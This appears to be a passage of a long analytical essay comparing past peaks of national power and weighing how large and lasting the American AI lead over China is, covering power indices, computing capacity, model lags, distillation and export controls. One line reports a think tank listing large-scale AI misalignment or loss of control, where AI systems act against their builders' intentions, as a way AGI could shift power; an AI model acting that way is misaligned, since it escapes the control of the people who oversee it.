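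The common claim that the United States once produced half of the world's total output is probably wrong. One likely source is a 1948 memorandum by the American diplomat George Kennan, who wrote that the country had about half of the world's wealth. But wealth is not the same as annual output, and the memorandum was not an economic study.

Maddison gave no world total for 1945, but his other figures can be used to test whether the United States produced half of it. He put American output at $1,645 billion in 1945 and the output of all other countries at about $3,870 billion in 1950. If the United States had produced half the total in 1945, the other countries would also have produced $1,645 billion, and their output would have had to grow by almost 19 per cent a year to reach its 1950 level. If it grew by a more believable 5 to 7 per cent a year, the American share in 1945 was 35 to 37 per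 cent. By 1950 that share had fallen to 27 per cent.

"Half" is closer to the truth for manufacturing. Bairoch estimated that the United States still had 45 per cent of world manufacturing output in 1953. But the 1945 peak was partly a product of the war, and American output fell by a fifth in 1946, when arms production stopped.

The American economic lead over the second state was still far larger than in 2000, with output between four and five times that of either Britain or the Soviet Union. The American navy had about a hundred aircraft carriers of all sizes. On land, however, the Soviet Union had over 11 million people under arms to the United States' 12 million, and Brooks and Wohlforth judge that it kept overall military parity. The United States then cut its forces to about 1.5 million by 1947, while the Soviet Union kept nearly twice as many.

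### The nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not have many. Declassified figures show two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) describes how hard they would have been to use. The military stored the early bombs in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, all at one base in New Mexico.

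Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued soon after the war that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government instead offered in 1946 to give up its bombs under an international authority, but only once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators.

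The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin compliant either. He blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those planes had not been modified to carry atomic weapons.

American officers doubted that the bomb would win a war. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or prevent Soviet armies from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The United States could therefore have carried out the attack and still lost Western Europe, the territory it most wanted to defend. Truman would also have had to start this war soon after telling Americans that the Second World War was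 over.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later, and Truman announced the test in September. The bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Three weeks after the explosion, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet test.

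The CIA's error affects how far one can generalise from this case. The monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage mainly because bombs were scarce and the Soviet army was already in central Europe. By 1953, though, the United States had more than a thousand bombs. If the monopoly had lasted until then, as the CIA expected, American leaders would have faced the question of preventive war from a much stronger position, and Truman's restraint would have been tested more severely. The case supports the view that a short monopoly on a new weapon need not bring domination, but it is weaker evidence about a monopoly that lasts until the weapon is plentiful.

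### The five peaks compared

The table uses Maddison's benchmark years closest to each peak. For 1945 it uses the estimate above, and for 2000 the American figures at purchasing power parity.

| Peak | Share of world output | Output compared with second state | Military strength | Technology | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, AD 14 | 24% | 0.9 times (Han China) | Unmatched in its region | Small lead over neighbours | Mediterranean and western Europe |
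| Qing China, 1820 | 33% | 6 times (Russia), or 1.5 times Britain with all of India | Strongest in East Asia | Behind Europe in weapons and industry | East and Inner Asia |
| Britain, 1870 | 9%, or 21% with India | 0.5 times (China) | First at sea, smaller army than France or Russia | First in industry, with rivals catching up | Coasts worldwide |
| United States, 1945 | 35–37% | 4 to 5 times (Britain, Soviet Union) | First at sea and in the air, matched on land | Sole nuclear power | Worldwide, weaker inside Eurasia |
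| United States, about 2000 | 23% | 2.3 times (China) | First in nearly everything but troop numbers | Broad lead | Worldwide |
| **Largest** | United States, 1945, narrowly | Qing China, or the United States in 1945 if India counts as British | United States, about 2000 | United States: 1945 for one weapon, 2000 for breadth | United States, about 2000 |

Brooks and Wohlforth therefore seem right about the breadth of the American lead after the Cold War. They also claim that only the United States of 1945 had a larger economic lead in modern history. That is true if the comparison is with the European great powers, but Qing China also had a larger lead. An AI leader would need well over 37 per cent of world output, or more than six times the output of the second state, to set a clear record. Qing China had close to 37 per cent, and six times the output of the second state, but lost a war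 to Britain two decades later.

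## Would the standard measures of national power register an AI lead?

Output alone would have been a poor guide to the outcome of the First Opium War, so it matters whether the other standard measures would register an AI lead better. Political scientists mostly use two: one averages several kinds of resources, and the other adjusts a country's output for how rich its people are.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

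A large part of the statistical research on war relies on the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Its current edition is part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers all states from 1816 to 2022. The project behind it began collecting such figures in the 1960s, at first for the major powers only. It takes six indicators, works out each state's share of the world total for each one, and averages the shares:

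CINC = (military spending + military personnel + energy use + iron and steel output + urban population + total population) ÷ 6

Singer (1988), in *Reconstructing the Correlates of War Dataset on Material Capabilities of States, 1816–1985*, explains that the six indicators represent military, industrial and demographic strength. Each type of strength has two indicators and so makes up a third of the score.

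Rounded public figures for 2022 give approximate scores for the United States and China. The military spending figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the troop figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and the rest from the World Steel Association, the Energy Institute and the United Nations. The official scores will differ somewhat, partly because Correlates of War counts only the inhabitants of larger cities as urban.

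| Share of world total, 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 39% | 13% |
| Military personnel | 7% | 10% |
| Energy use | 16% | 26% |
| Iron and steel output | 4% | 54% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Total population | 4% | 18% |
| **Average (approximate CINC)** | **12.7%** | **23.5%** |

By this measure China is nearly twice as strong as the United States. Steel accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference. Without steel and the two population figures, the United States leads by 20.7 to 16.3.

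China already scored higher than the United States in 2007, when American output was about four times China's at market exchange rates. Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* lists the scores as 0.199 for China and 0.142 for the United States. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, probably few observers would accept this ranking. The post cites the political scientist Phil Arena's complaint that the index gives too much weight to raw materials and ignores the quality of armies. It also suggests that the ranking might be right in one sense, since the United States might be unable to conquer China in a total war.

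The quality of the data also varies greatly between states and years, according to Correlates of War. A typo in the number of Russian troops once raised Russia's score for 2000 from about 0.05 to 0.11.

Researchers designed the index to compare countries across two centuries with a single measure, not to register an AI lead. Steel was a reasonable guide to a country's ability to fight an industrial war in 1914 or 1942. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) argues that treating such an index as a measure of a state's general ability to impose its will is a category mistake, because different resources serve different purposes and there is no common unit for adding them up.

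### Beckley's index

In *The power of nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues that most indicators of power have the more basic fault of counting a country's resources without deducting what it costs to keep the country going. A billion people produce a great deal, but they also need food, policing and care in old age. Gross figures therefore exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries such as China and India. In his book *Unrivaled*, he recommends something like a balance sheet, with a nation's assets on one side and its costs on the other.

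Few countries have accounts of this kind for the nineteenth century, so Beckley uses a shortcut that he takes from Paul Bairoch. He multiplies GDP by GDP per head, the same combined measure that Lind later used for her great-power thresholds. With *Y* for output and *P* for population, the index is

*Y* × (*Y* ÷ *P*) = *Y*² ÷ *P*

Beckley tested his index in three ways. First, he looked at long rivalries in which one side had more total resources and the other was richer per head: Britain against China, Japan against China, Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union. In each case, the side that was richer per head came out ahead. He then compared how well different indicators predicted the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years, and his index did better than the gross indicators. Finally, he put his index into statistical studies that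 leading journals had recently published, and it improved the fit of most of them. This last result is the weakest of the three because it uses data the studies already contained, not new cases.

Maddison's figures allow a check of Beckley's index against the rivalry between Britain and China. In 1820 Britain had 16 per cent of China's output but 2.8 times its income per head, and multiplying the two puts Britain's score at 45 per cent of China's. By 1870 Britain had half of China's output and six times its income per head, a lead of more than 3 to 1 on the index. Their scores were level around 1850. The index therefore matches the outcome of the rivalry as a whole, and does so decades before GDP would, but it probably still put China ahead during the First Opium War, which Britain won.

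In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Layne introduced three reviews of Beckley's book, each of which found a different problem. Mauro Gilli, who studies military technology, doubted that multiplying GDP by GDP per head measures net output, since the formula subtracts nothing. Emma Ashford, then at the Cato Institute, pointed out that it also leaves out investment flows, human capital and security costs, although Beckley stresses their importance. She also found that he counted costs inconsistently, including domestic security in China's but leaving the National Guard and a separate fund for overseas wars out of America's.

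Shifrinson, like Lind, pointed to the Soviet Union, which on Beckley's own data had competed with the United States while having only about a ninth of its net resources. Beckley replied that the Soviet Union had been a much closer competitor than China was. He put the Soviet economy at roughly 60 per cent of the American one, and Soviet income per head at 50 per cent of the American level. China's economy was also at 60 per cent when he wrote, but its income per head was at only 20 per cent.

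Multiplying those figures gives the Soviet Union 30 per cent of the American score and China 12. The American lead over the Soviet Union is therefore 3.3 to 1, far below the nine to one that Shifrinson had taken from the book. Such discrepancies are likely because the formula squares output, and with it any error in output. In Lind's figures for 2023, which use purchasing power parity, China's score is 36 per cent of the American one. At market exchange rates, China's GDP is about half as large relative to America's, so its score drops to a quarter of that, or 9 per cent. Kitchen mentions that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated their methods. That change would have multiplied Nigeria's score on Beckley's index by 3.6.

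### A tenfold rise in output

Suppose AI raises American output tenfold while population and troop numbers stay the same. Suppose also that energy use and steel output only double, because much of the new output is software and services, and that nothing changes in other countries. The military budget could stay the same or grow with the economy. The table shows the American score divided by China's, using the 2022 shares above for CINC and Lind's 2023 figures for the other two measures.

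| United States ÷ China | Before | After, same military budget | After, tenfold military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| GDP (purchasing power parity) | 0.77 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Beckley's index | 2.8 | 280 | 280 |

The lead in GDP would exceed Qing China's six-to-one lead. On CINC, the United States would still trail China if its military budget stayed the same, and would barely pass China if it spent ten times as much on its military. On Beckley's index, the American score would rise a hundredfold whether or not military spending rose. Neither index gives a very reliable result here.

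An AI lead would hardly change a country's CINC score because half the index is based on counts of troops, city dwellers and total population, which stay the same even if machines take over the work of soldiers and clerks. If the United States had all the world's military spending, energy use and steel output, it would still score only about 53 per cent. Data centres count towards the energy component, but running a hundred gigawatts of them all year, about the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors, would raise the American score by less than 0.2 of a percentage point, even after allowing for the fuel lost in generating the power.

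The low figure makes some sense, though. A country that produced ten times as much but bought no more weapons would not immediately have a stronger army. CINC at least distinguishes between the two military budgets, which Beckley's index cannot do.

The hundredfold rise comes mostly from the squaring. Suppose a country has an income of $80,000 a head and spends $20,000 of it on unavoidable upkeep, leaving a surplus of $60,000. If income rises tenfold to $800,000 and upkeep stays the same, the surplus grows to $780,000, or 13 times as much. It could grow a hundredfold only if upkeep took 91 per cent of income to begin with, which might be true of a society near subsistence but is not true of the United States.

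It is also unclear whether the population, *P*, should include AI workers. If nine AI workers joined every human being and each produced as much as a person, output would rise tenfold. Beckley's index would then rise a hundredfold if *P* counted only humans, but tenfold if it counted the AI workers too. AI workers need chips and electricity but not pensions or schools, so it would be wrong either to count them as people or to treat them as free.

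In Beckley's historical cases, income per head presumably helped to predict who won because richer countries usually also had better engineers, officials and officers. An AI boom could raise income without improving any of them. Even in the past, the connection between income and military strength was loose. According to another post on Duck of Minerva, replying to Beckley, low incomes can make it cheaper to develop, build and field forces.

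Before the present AI boom, Gilli made a related argument that a technological revolution could change which national traits produce wealth and power. If automation replaced workers on a large scale, China's ageing population might become less of a burden, while a country with a growing population would have to find incomes for people without jobs. Beckley answered that the United States already dominated artificial intelligence, robotics and similar industries, with three to six times China's share of the value added. This is a good reason to expect an American lead, but it does not defend the index against Gilli's argument that the old relation between population and power may break down whichever country leads.

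### How falling prices hide gains from GDP

Statisticians might not notice a tenfold rise in output, although the hypothetical assumed they would. GDP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay for them, and AI could make some services extremely cheap.

Suppose lawyers draft a million contracts a year at $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. AI then cuts the price to $1, and customers order 100 million contracts. Spending on contracts falls to $100 million, although the country gets a hundred times as many. Customers will spend the savings on something else, so total GDP need not fall, but it does not reflect the increase in contracts.

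Statisticians correct for price changes to calculate "real" GDP, which in principle solves the problem. At the old price, 100 million contracts would be worth $100 billion. But if statisticians treat the AI contract as a new product instead of a cheaper version of the old one, they miss the fall in price. Even if they recognise the fall, they also have to update the weight that contracts carry in the total. People now spend very little on contracts, so further growth in their number adds almost nothing to real GDP. In 1996, the economist William Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had missed most of an enormous fall in the cost of artificial light between oil lamps and modern bulbs.

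Government work is even harder to measure. National accounts usually value public services at what they cost to provide, because they aren't sold in a market. If a defence ministry replaced 10,000 planners with an AI system that produced better plans at a hundredth of the cost, its measured output could fall. GDP would therefore be especially poor at capturing some of the gains that matter most in a contest between states.

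The standard measures could also overstate an AI lead. A new data centre counts as investment as soon as a company builds it, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it, so a country could record an AI boom before AI had made it any stronger.

If two countries used cheap AI to the same extent, these errors would affect both, and the ratio of their GDPs would be roughly right. GDP is least reliable as a measure of the power gap when one country uses far more AI than the other, which is also when people would most want to rely on it. Counts of physical goods, such as ships, drones or power stations, are a useful check because a fall in price does not reduce the count.

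### Counting chips, AI workers and users

Analysts could instead measure AI directly. Kitchen suggests asking of any such measure how closely it tracks the resource that analysts care about, and how that resource is supposed to affect other states. Analysts also need to know what kind of advantage they are looking for. Advantage depends on rank in some fields and on the distance between competitors in others, and in a few the leader takes nearly everything.

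Installed computing capacity is the easiest of the candidate measures to count, because large data centres are hard to hide and analysts can convert different chips into a common unit, such as operations per second. But capacity is an input, as steel was, and has some of the same faults. Better software gets more work out of the same chips, so a country with less hardware may be closer to the leader than it appears. Some capacity is used for advertising and entertainment, which contribute little to military power. It can also be unclear which country to credit, because a company from one country may own a data centre in another, whose government could seize it or switch off the electricity.

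AI labour in use is closer to what matters. In its simplest form, the measure is

AI workers = (computing capacity × share used for work) ÷ capacity needed to match one person

If better software halves the computing capacity needed to match one person, the number of AI workers doubles without any new chips. A count of hardware would miss this increase. But the number of AI workers depends on the job, since a system might do a month of programming in an hour and be useless at repairing a submarine. Adding the two kinds of work together raises the same problem as CINC, which needs a rule for how many soldiers equal a ton of steel. AI workers may also sit idle while they wait for a person to approve their work. Separate counts for software, weapons design and logistics would be more informative than one total.

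The adoption rate, meaning the share of firms or government offices that use AI, indicates whether the technology has spread through a country's own economy. Surveys can measure it fairly cheaply, but they usually can't distinguish a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI from one whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help. Armed forces are also unlikely to answer them truthfully. A country can have a high adoption rate even if its AI is mediocre.

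Each of these measures would show an AI lead sooner than CINC or GDP would. The best indicators are probably capacity for what a country could do in a few years and adoption for what it can do now. Estimating a power gap from any of these measures also requires an account of how AI changes what one state can make another do.

### How capability becomes power

Ashley Tellis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000) for the US Army because they thought the older indexes did not suit an economy based on knowledge. Their framework has three levels. The first is national resources, which include technology, enterprise, skills, capital and raw materials. The second is national performance, the ability of a government and society to set goals and mobilise those resources, often under pressure from rivals. The third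 is military capability, which results from the first two and depends on strategy, training, doctrine and willingness to innovate as well as on budgets and equipment.

Chips and AI models belong at the framework's first level. A country could lead the world in them and still have a government that can't direct them to public purposes, or generals who refuse to change how they fight. The framework shows where an AI lead might fail to turn into national power, which no index does. But it has no agreed weights and produces no ratio, so it can't show whether one state's lead is larger than another's was.

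The Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security) applies similar reasoning to AI in its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, and assumes for the sake of argument that it exists or soon will. It argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. That would require AGI to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. In some cases, the conversion "could prove unworkable".

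A system might design an excellent missile, for instance, that the country has no factory to build. It might also do a job well but at a higher price than the people who already do it. CNAS names five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those who built them
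- political effects that follow from the rest

The fourth could weaken the leader, and so could the fifth, if AI put many people out of work and divided the country. A measure that counts only AI capability would show a gain in both cases.

CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and an obvious objection to its argument is that an AI system that does the work of engineers, planners and instructors could take on part of the conversion itself, whereas steam engines could not reorganise the Qing army. The objection is strongest where a shortage of expertise holds up conversion, weaker where the obstacle is a factory that takes years to build, and weakest where the obstacle is political. Expert advice would not have won over the powerful subjects who resisted reform in the older systems of states that Wohlforth and colleagues studied.

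Kitchen recommends war games and other simulations to test how much an advantage helps in practice. He thinks decision-makers often judge their position correctly but overestimate what they can do with it, partly because they underrate the opponent's will and inventiveness. Repeated rounds of a simulation can also show whether a stronger but less committed side loses interest.

Governments will have to act on some estimate in the meantime. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, but warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor observable. On the hypothetical figures above, officials in Beijing who trusted CINC would think China was roughly equal to the United States, while officials in Washington who trusted Beckley's index would think the United States led by 280 to 1. Layne argues that war becomes more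 likely when two great powers each misjudge the balance between them.

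## How large is today's AI lead, and how fast do rivals copy it?

In late 2026 the United States is far ahead of China in computing capacity but only months ahead in the quality of its AI models. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made itself.

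The United States has 72% of the world's computing capacity, about 7 times as much as the second-ranked country and 2.6 times as much as all other countries combined. Its share of world output was never that large, even in 1945. But computing capacity is an input, and Chinese companies have built models nearly as good as the American ones with a fraction of the capacity.

### Chips and computing capacity

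The American share of new capacity is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch's figures. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips over the whole period, but those chips were weaker on average.

Other estimates of the lead run from 5 to 1 up to 16 to 1. The lower ratio comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which puts about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The higher comes from *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk. Analysts have trouble counting the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and the chips that smugglers bring in. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips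 made up about a third of China's capacity by the end of 2025, but its range for the number of smuggled chips extends from less than half the median to more than twice it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at nearly the same total by two independent methods, but claims to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

China can't yet make up the difference at home. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Huawei's planned chip for 2029 would have about 40 per cent of the training performance of the chip Nvidia is releasing in 2026, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. China does have plenty of electricity to run many weak chips linked together. It added more than eight times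 as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. But it would first have to make enough chips, and Huawei says it cannot meet demand even inside China.

### How many months behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with "closed" models, which are available only through the developer's service. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. China has closed models too, but one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in Epoch's data for spring 2026.

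In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. It then averaged these delays. Epoch used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it won in 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and because American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models.

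In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking skills alone, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute trusts the network result less because it ran few scenarios, and it can't tell whether a model failed for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also did not tune the models for the tests, so they may be slightly better than they looked. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on a different set of cyber tests.

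Private tests suggest a longer lag. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps unintentionally. But private tests may overstate the lag. *How far behind are open models* points out that people who run these tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

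Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret than gaps in months. In early December, the leading American model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the leading Chinese one was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model scored 8 per cent lower on one index, a level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it scored 28 per cent lower, 47 against 65, on another index from the same testing firm. Two months earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at about 3 per cent. Six months is probably a fair central estimate of the lag, though three and ten are both defensible.

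Even if China's models are only slightly behind those of the United States, China has less AI labour because it has less computing capacity, which copying models does not increase. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for an earlier model because it had run out of capacity, according to Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. If both countries had equally good and efficient models and used the same share of their capacity for work, a 7 to 1 lead in capacity would still give the United States seven times as many AI workers.

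### Money and researchers

The American lead in private investment is larger than the lead in chips. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, almost 12 to 1, though this leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

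China is much closer to the United States in AI talent. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them now stay there to work. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 the United States employed 42 per cent of leading researchers and China 28 per cent. So the American lead in talent depends partly on continuing to attract Chinese graduates, which is as much a matter of visas and politics as of technology.

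### How does a lead leak?

Publication is the oldest way for AI advances to reach rivals. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. American companies have since become more secretive about their best models, while many Chinese companies release theirs for free, so American companies now learn some things from Chinese ones.

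A developer can also imitate a stronger model it can't see inside by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware reports that many people in the industry think distillation explains much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese developers deny it. Distillation saves the follower a lot of trial and error, but it doesn't provide chips and can't by itself take the follower past the model it is copying.

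Sometimes knowing that an idea works is enough for a rival to copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model 130 days later. Machines are much harder to reverse engineer. Heffernan reports that a Shanghai company announced a chip-printing machine in 2023 that has never gone into use, even though it was already well behind the best equipment from the Dutch company ASML. As Brooks and Wohlforth argue about jet engines, the skill to make these machines seems to come from years of building them.

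Theft could close the gap in models fastest, because a trained model is a file, and whoever copied it would get the product of the whole training run, much as Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a finished bomb design. Stolen documents also help rivals. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. Employees also take knowledge with them legally when they change jobs. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, moved to Samsung and then to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, where he became joint chief executive in 2017.

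### What could stop the leaks?

Export controls target chips, the part of AI that is hardest to copy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the effect depends heavily on which sales it allows. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of a recent Nvidia chip, the ratio would fall below four.

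Actual policy has been somewhere in between. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China an older chip, the H200. Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that the resulting rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Beijing has its own reasons to refuse them. Its regulators have reportedly told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips, which gives Huawei a protected market. Critics of export controls have long warned that the controls would push China into building its own chip industry. They may be right in the long run, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

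The US government has recently tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases as a result, and that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies also defend themselves better against distillation. The nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate, but the reported delays suggest that the controls can slow Chinese developers.

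Secrecy would protect ideas, which export controls can't. A company could hide its models' reasoning, keep its best model for internal use, or let fewer people see the whole method. If AI took over more of the research, a company would also need fewer employees who know enough to take it elsewhere. But a company can't earn money from customers on a model they can't use, and leading developers need a lot of money for chips. Researchers who can't talk to one another also repeat each other's mistakes. The United States kept the atomic bomb project secret at great expense, in wartime and with no customers, and its monopoly on the bomb still lasted only four years.

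### Does invention matter less than adoption?

If rivals copy each new model within a year, being first may not bring much lasting power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly that technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity and computing, change the balance of power mainly as they spread. He argues that the country that gains most is the one that spreads them through many ordinary industries, even if other countries invented more of them.

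Ding's strongest example is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He credits the many ordinary American mechanical engineers who brought machine tools and standard parts to one industry after another. Japan similarly led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but it never overtook the United States, which spread computers more widely.

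An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval Politika summarises in Russian, argues that the United States is better than China at adopting AI, though many observers think the reverse. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's model, they lacked the information systems to collect and process the data it needed, and many still kept records on paper.

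This argument is persuasive for office work but less so for factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, almost nine times as many as in the United States. China may therefore be better placed if the largest gains come from physical work.

A more general objection is that people had to install the technologies Ding studied, which took decades. AI that could reorganise a company by itself might spread much faster. If AI also speeds up its own development, a small lead in invention could grow before adoption had time to matter.

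### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI developers report that their models are doing more of their research and development. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made those ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still choose the research priorities.

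These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 70 per cent of their work takes as long as before, so research becomes only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). Experiments also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't provide more of them.

Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. For example, if a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 5 per cent, which brings another 2.5, and so on, the gains add up to about 20 per cent and then stop. They would continue without extra people or chips only if each gain brought another at least as large. When each gain is smaller than the last, AI can still speed up the leader's research, but the lead does not keep growing on its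 own.

Even a modest increase in research speed could lengthen a lead if the follower did not share it. If a follower is six months behind and the leader's research becomes 1.5 times as fast, then after a year the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12. The follower now needs another 12 months to reach the leader's current level. But the leader passed the follower's current level only eight months ago, and an estimate like Epoch's would show only that eight-month lag. Backward-looking estimates therefore understate the gap when the leader is accelerating.

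There is little sign of this so far. Epoch put the average lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while the lag in hacking skills fell. Followers can also use AI in their own research, including models they have copied. If the lag does grow in 2027, the new limits on chips and distillation will be at least as likely an explanation.

### Which assumptions make a lead last?

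In their early 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask three questions that help organise these disagreements. Will AI advance to superintelligence or remain limited and uneven? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China really racing to the frontier? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The table applies the first two questions to the length of a lead.

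| | Hard to copy | Easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances to superintelligence** | The lead lasts and may grow | The lead is brief, unless the leader can make it decisive within months |
| **AI remains limited and uneven** | The lead lasts as long as rivals lack chips and know-how | The lead is brief, and adoption matters most |

China's intentions matter most when copying is hard, because China would then fall further behind if it were content to follow, but might still catch up by its own efforts if it raced. If copying is easy, China can save money by waiting to copy.

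People who expect a lasting American lead must therefore assume that progress will be rapid and that either copying will become much harder than it has been or AI will become decisive before rivals can copy it. Models are currently easy to copy, but the machines that make advanced chips are not, so the United States is in different columns of the table for different layers of the technology.

### Is a company's lead a country's lead?

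Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas the American government owned its atomic bombs. Companies held about 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and their interests often differ from the government's. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips to China. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded wider use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which put the armed forces' access to some of the country's best AI in doubt.

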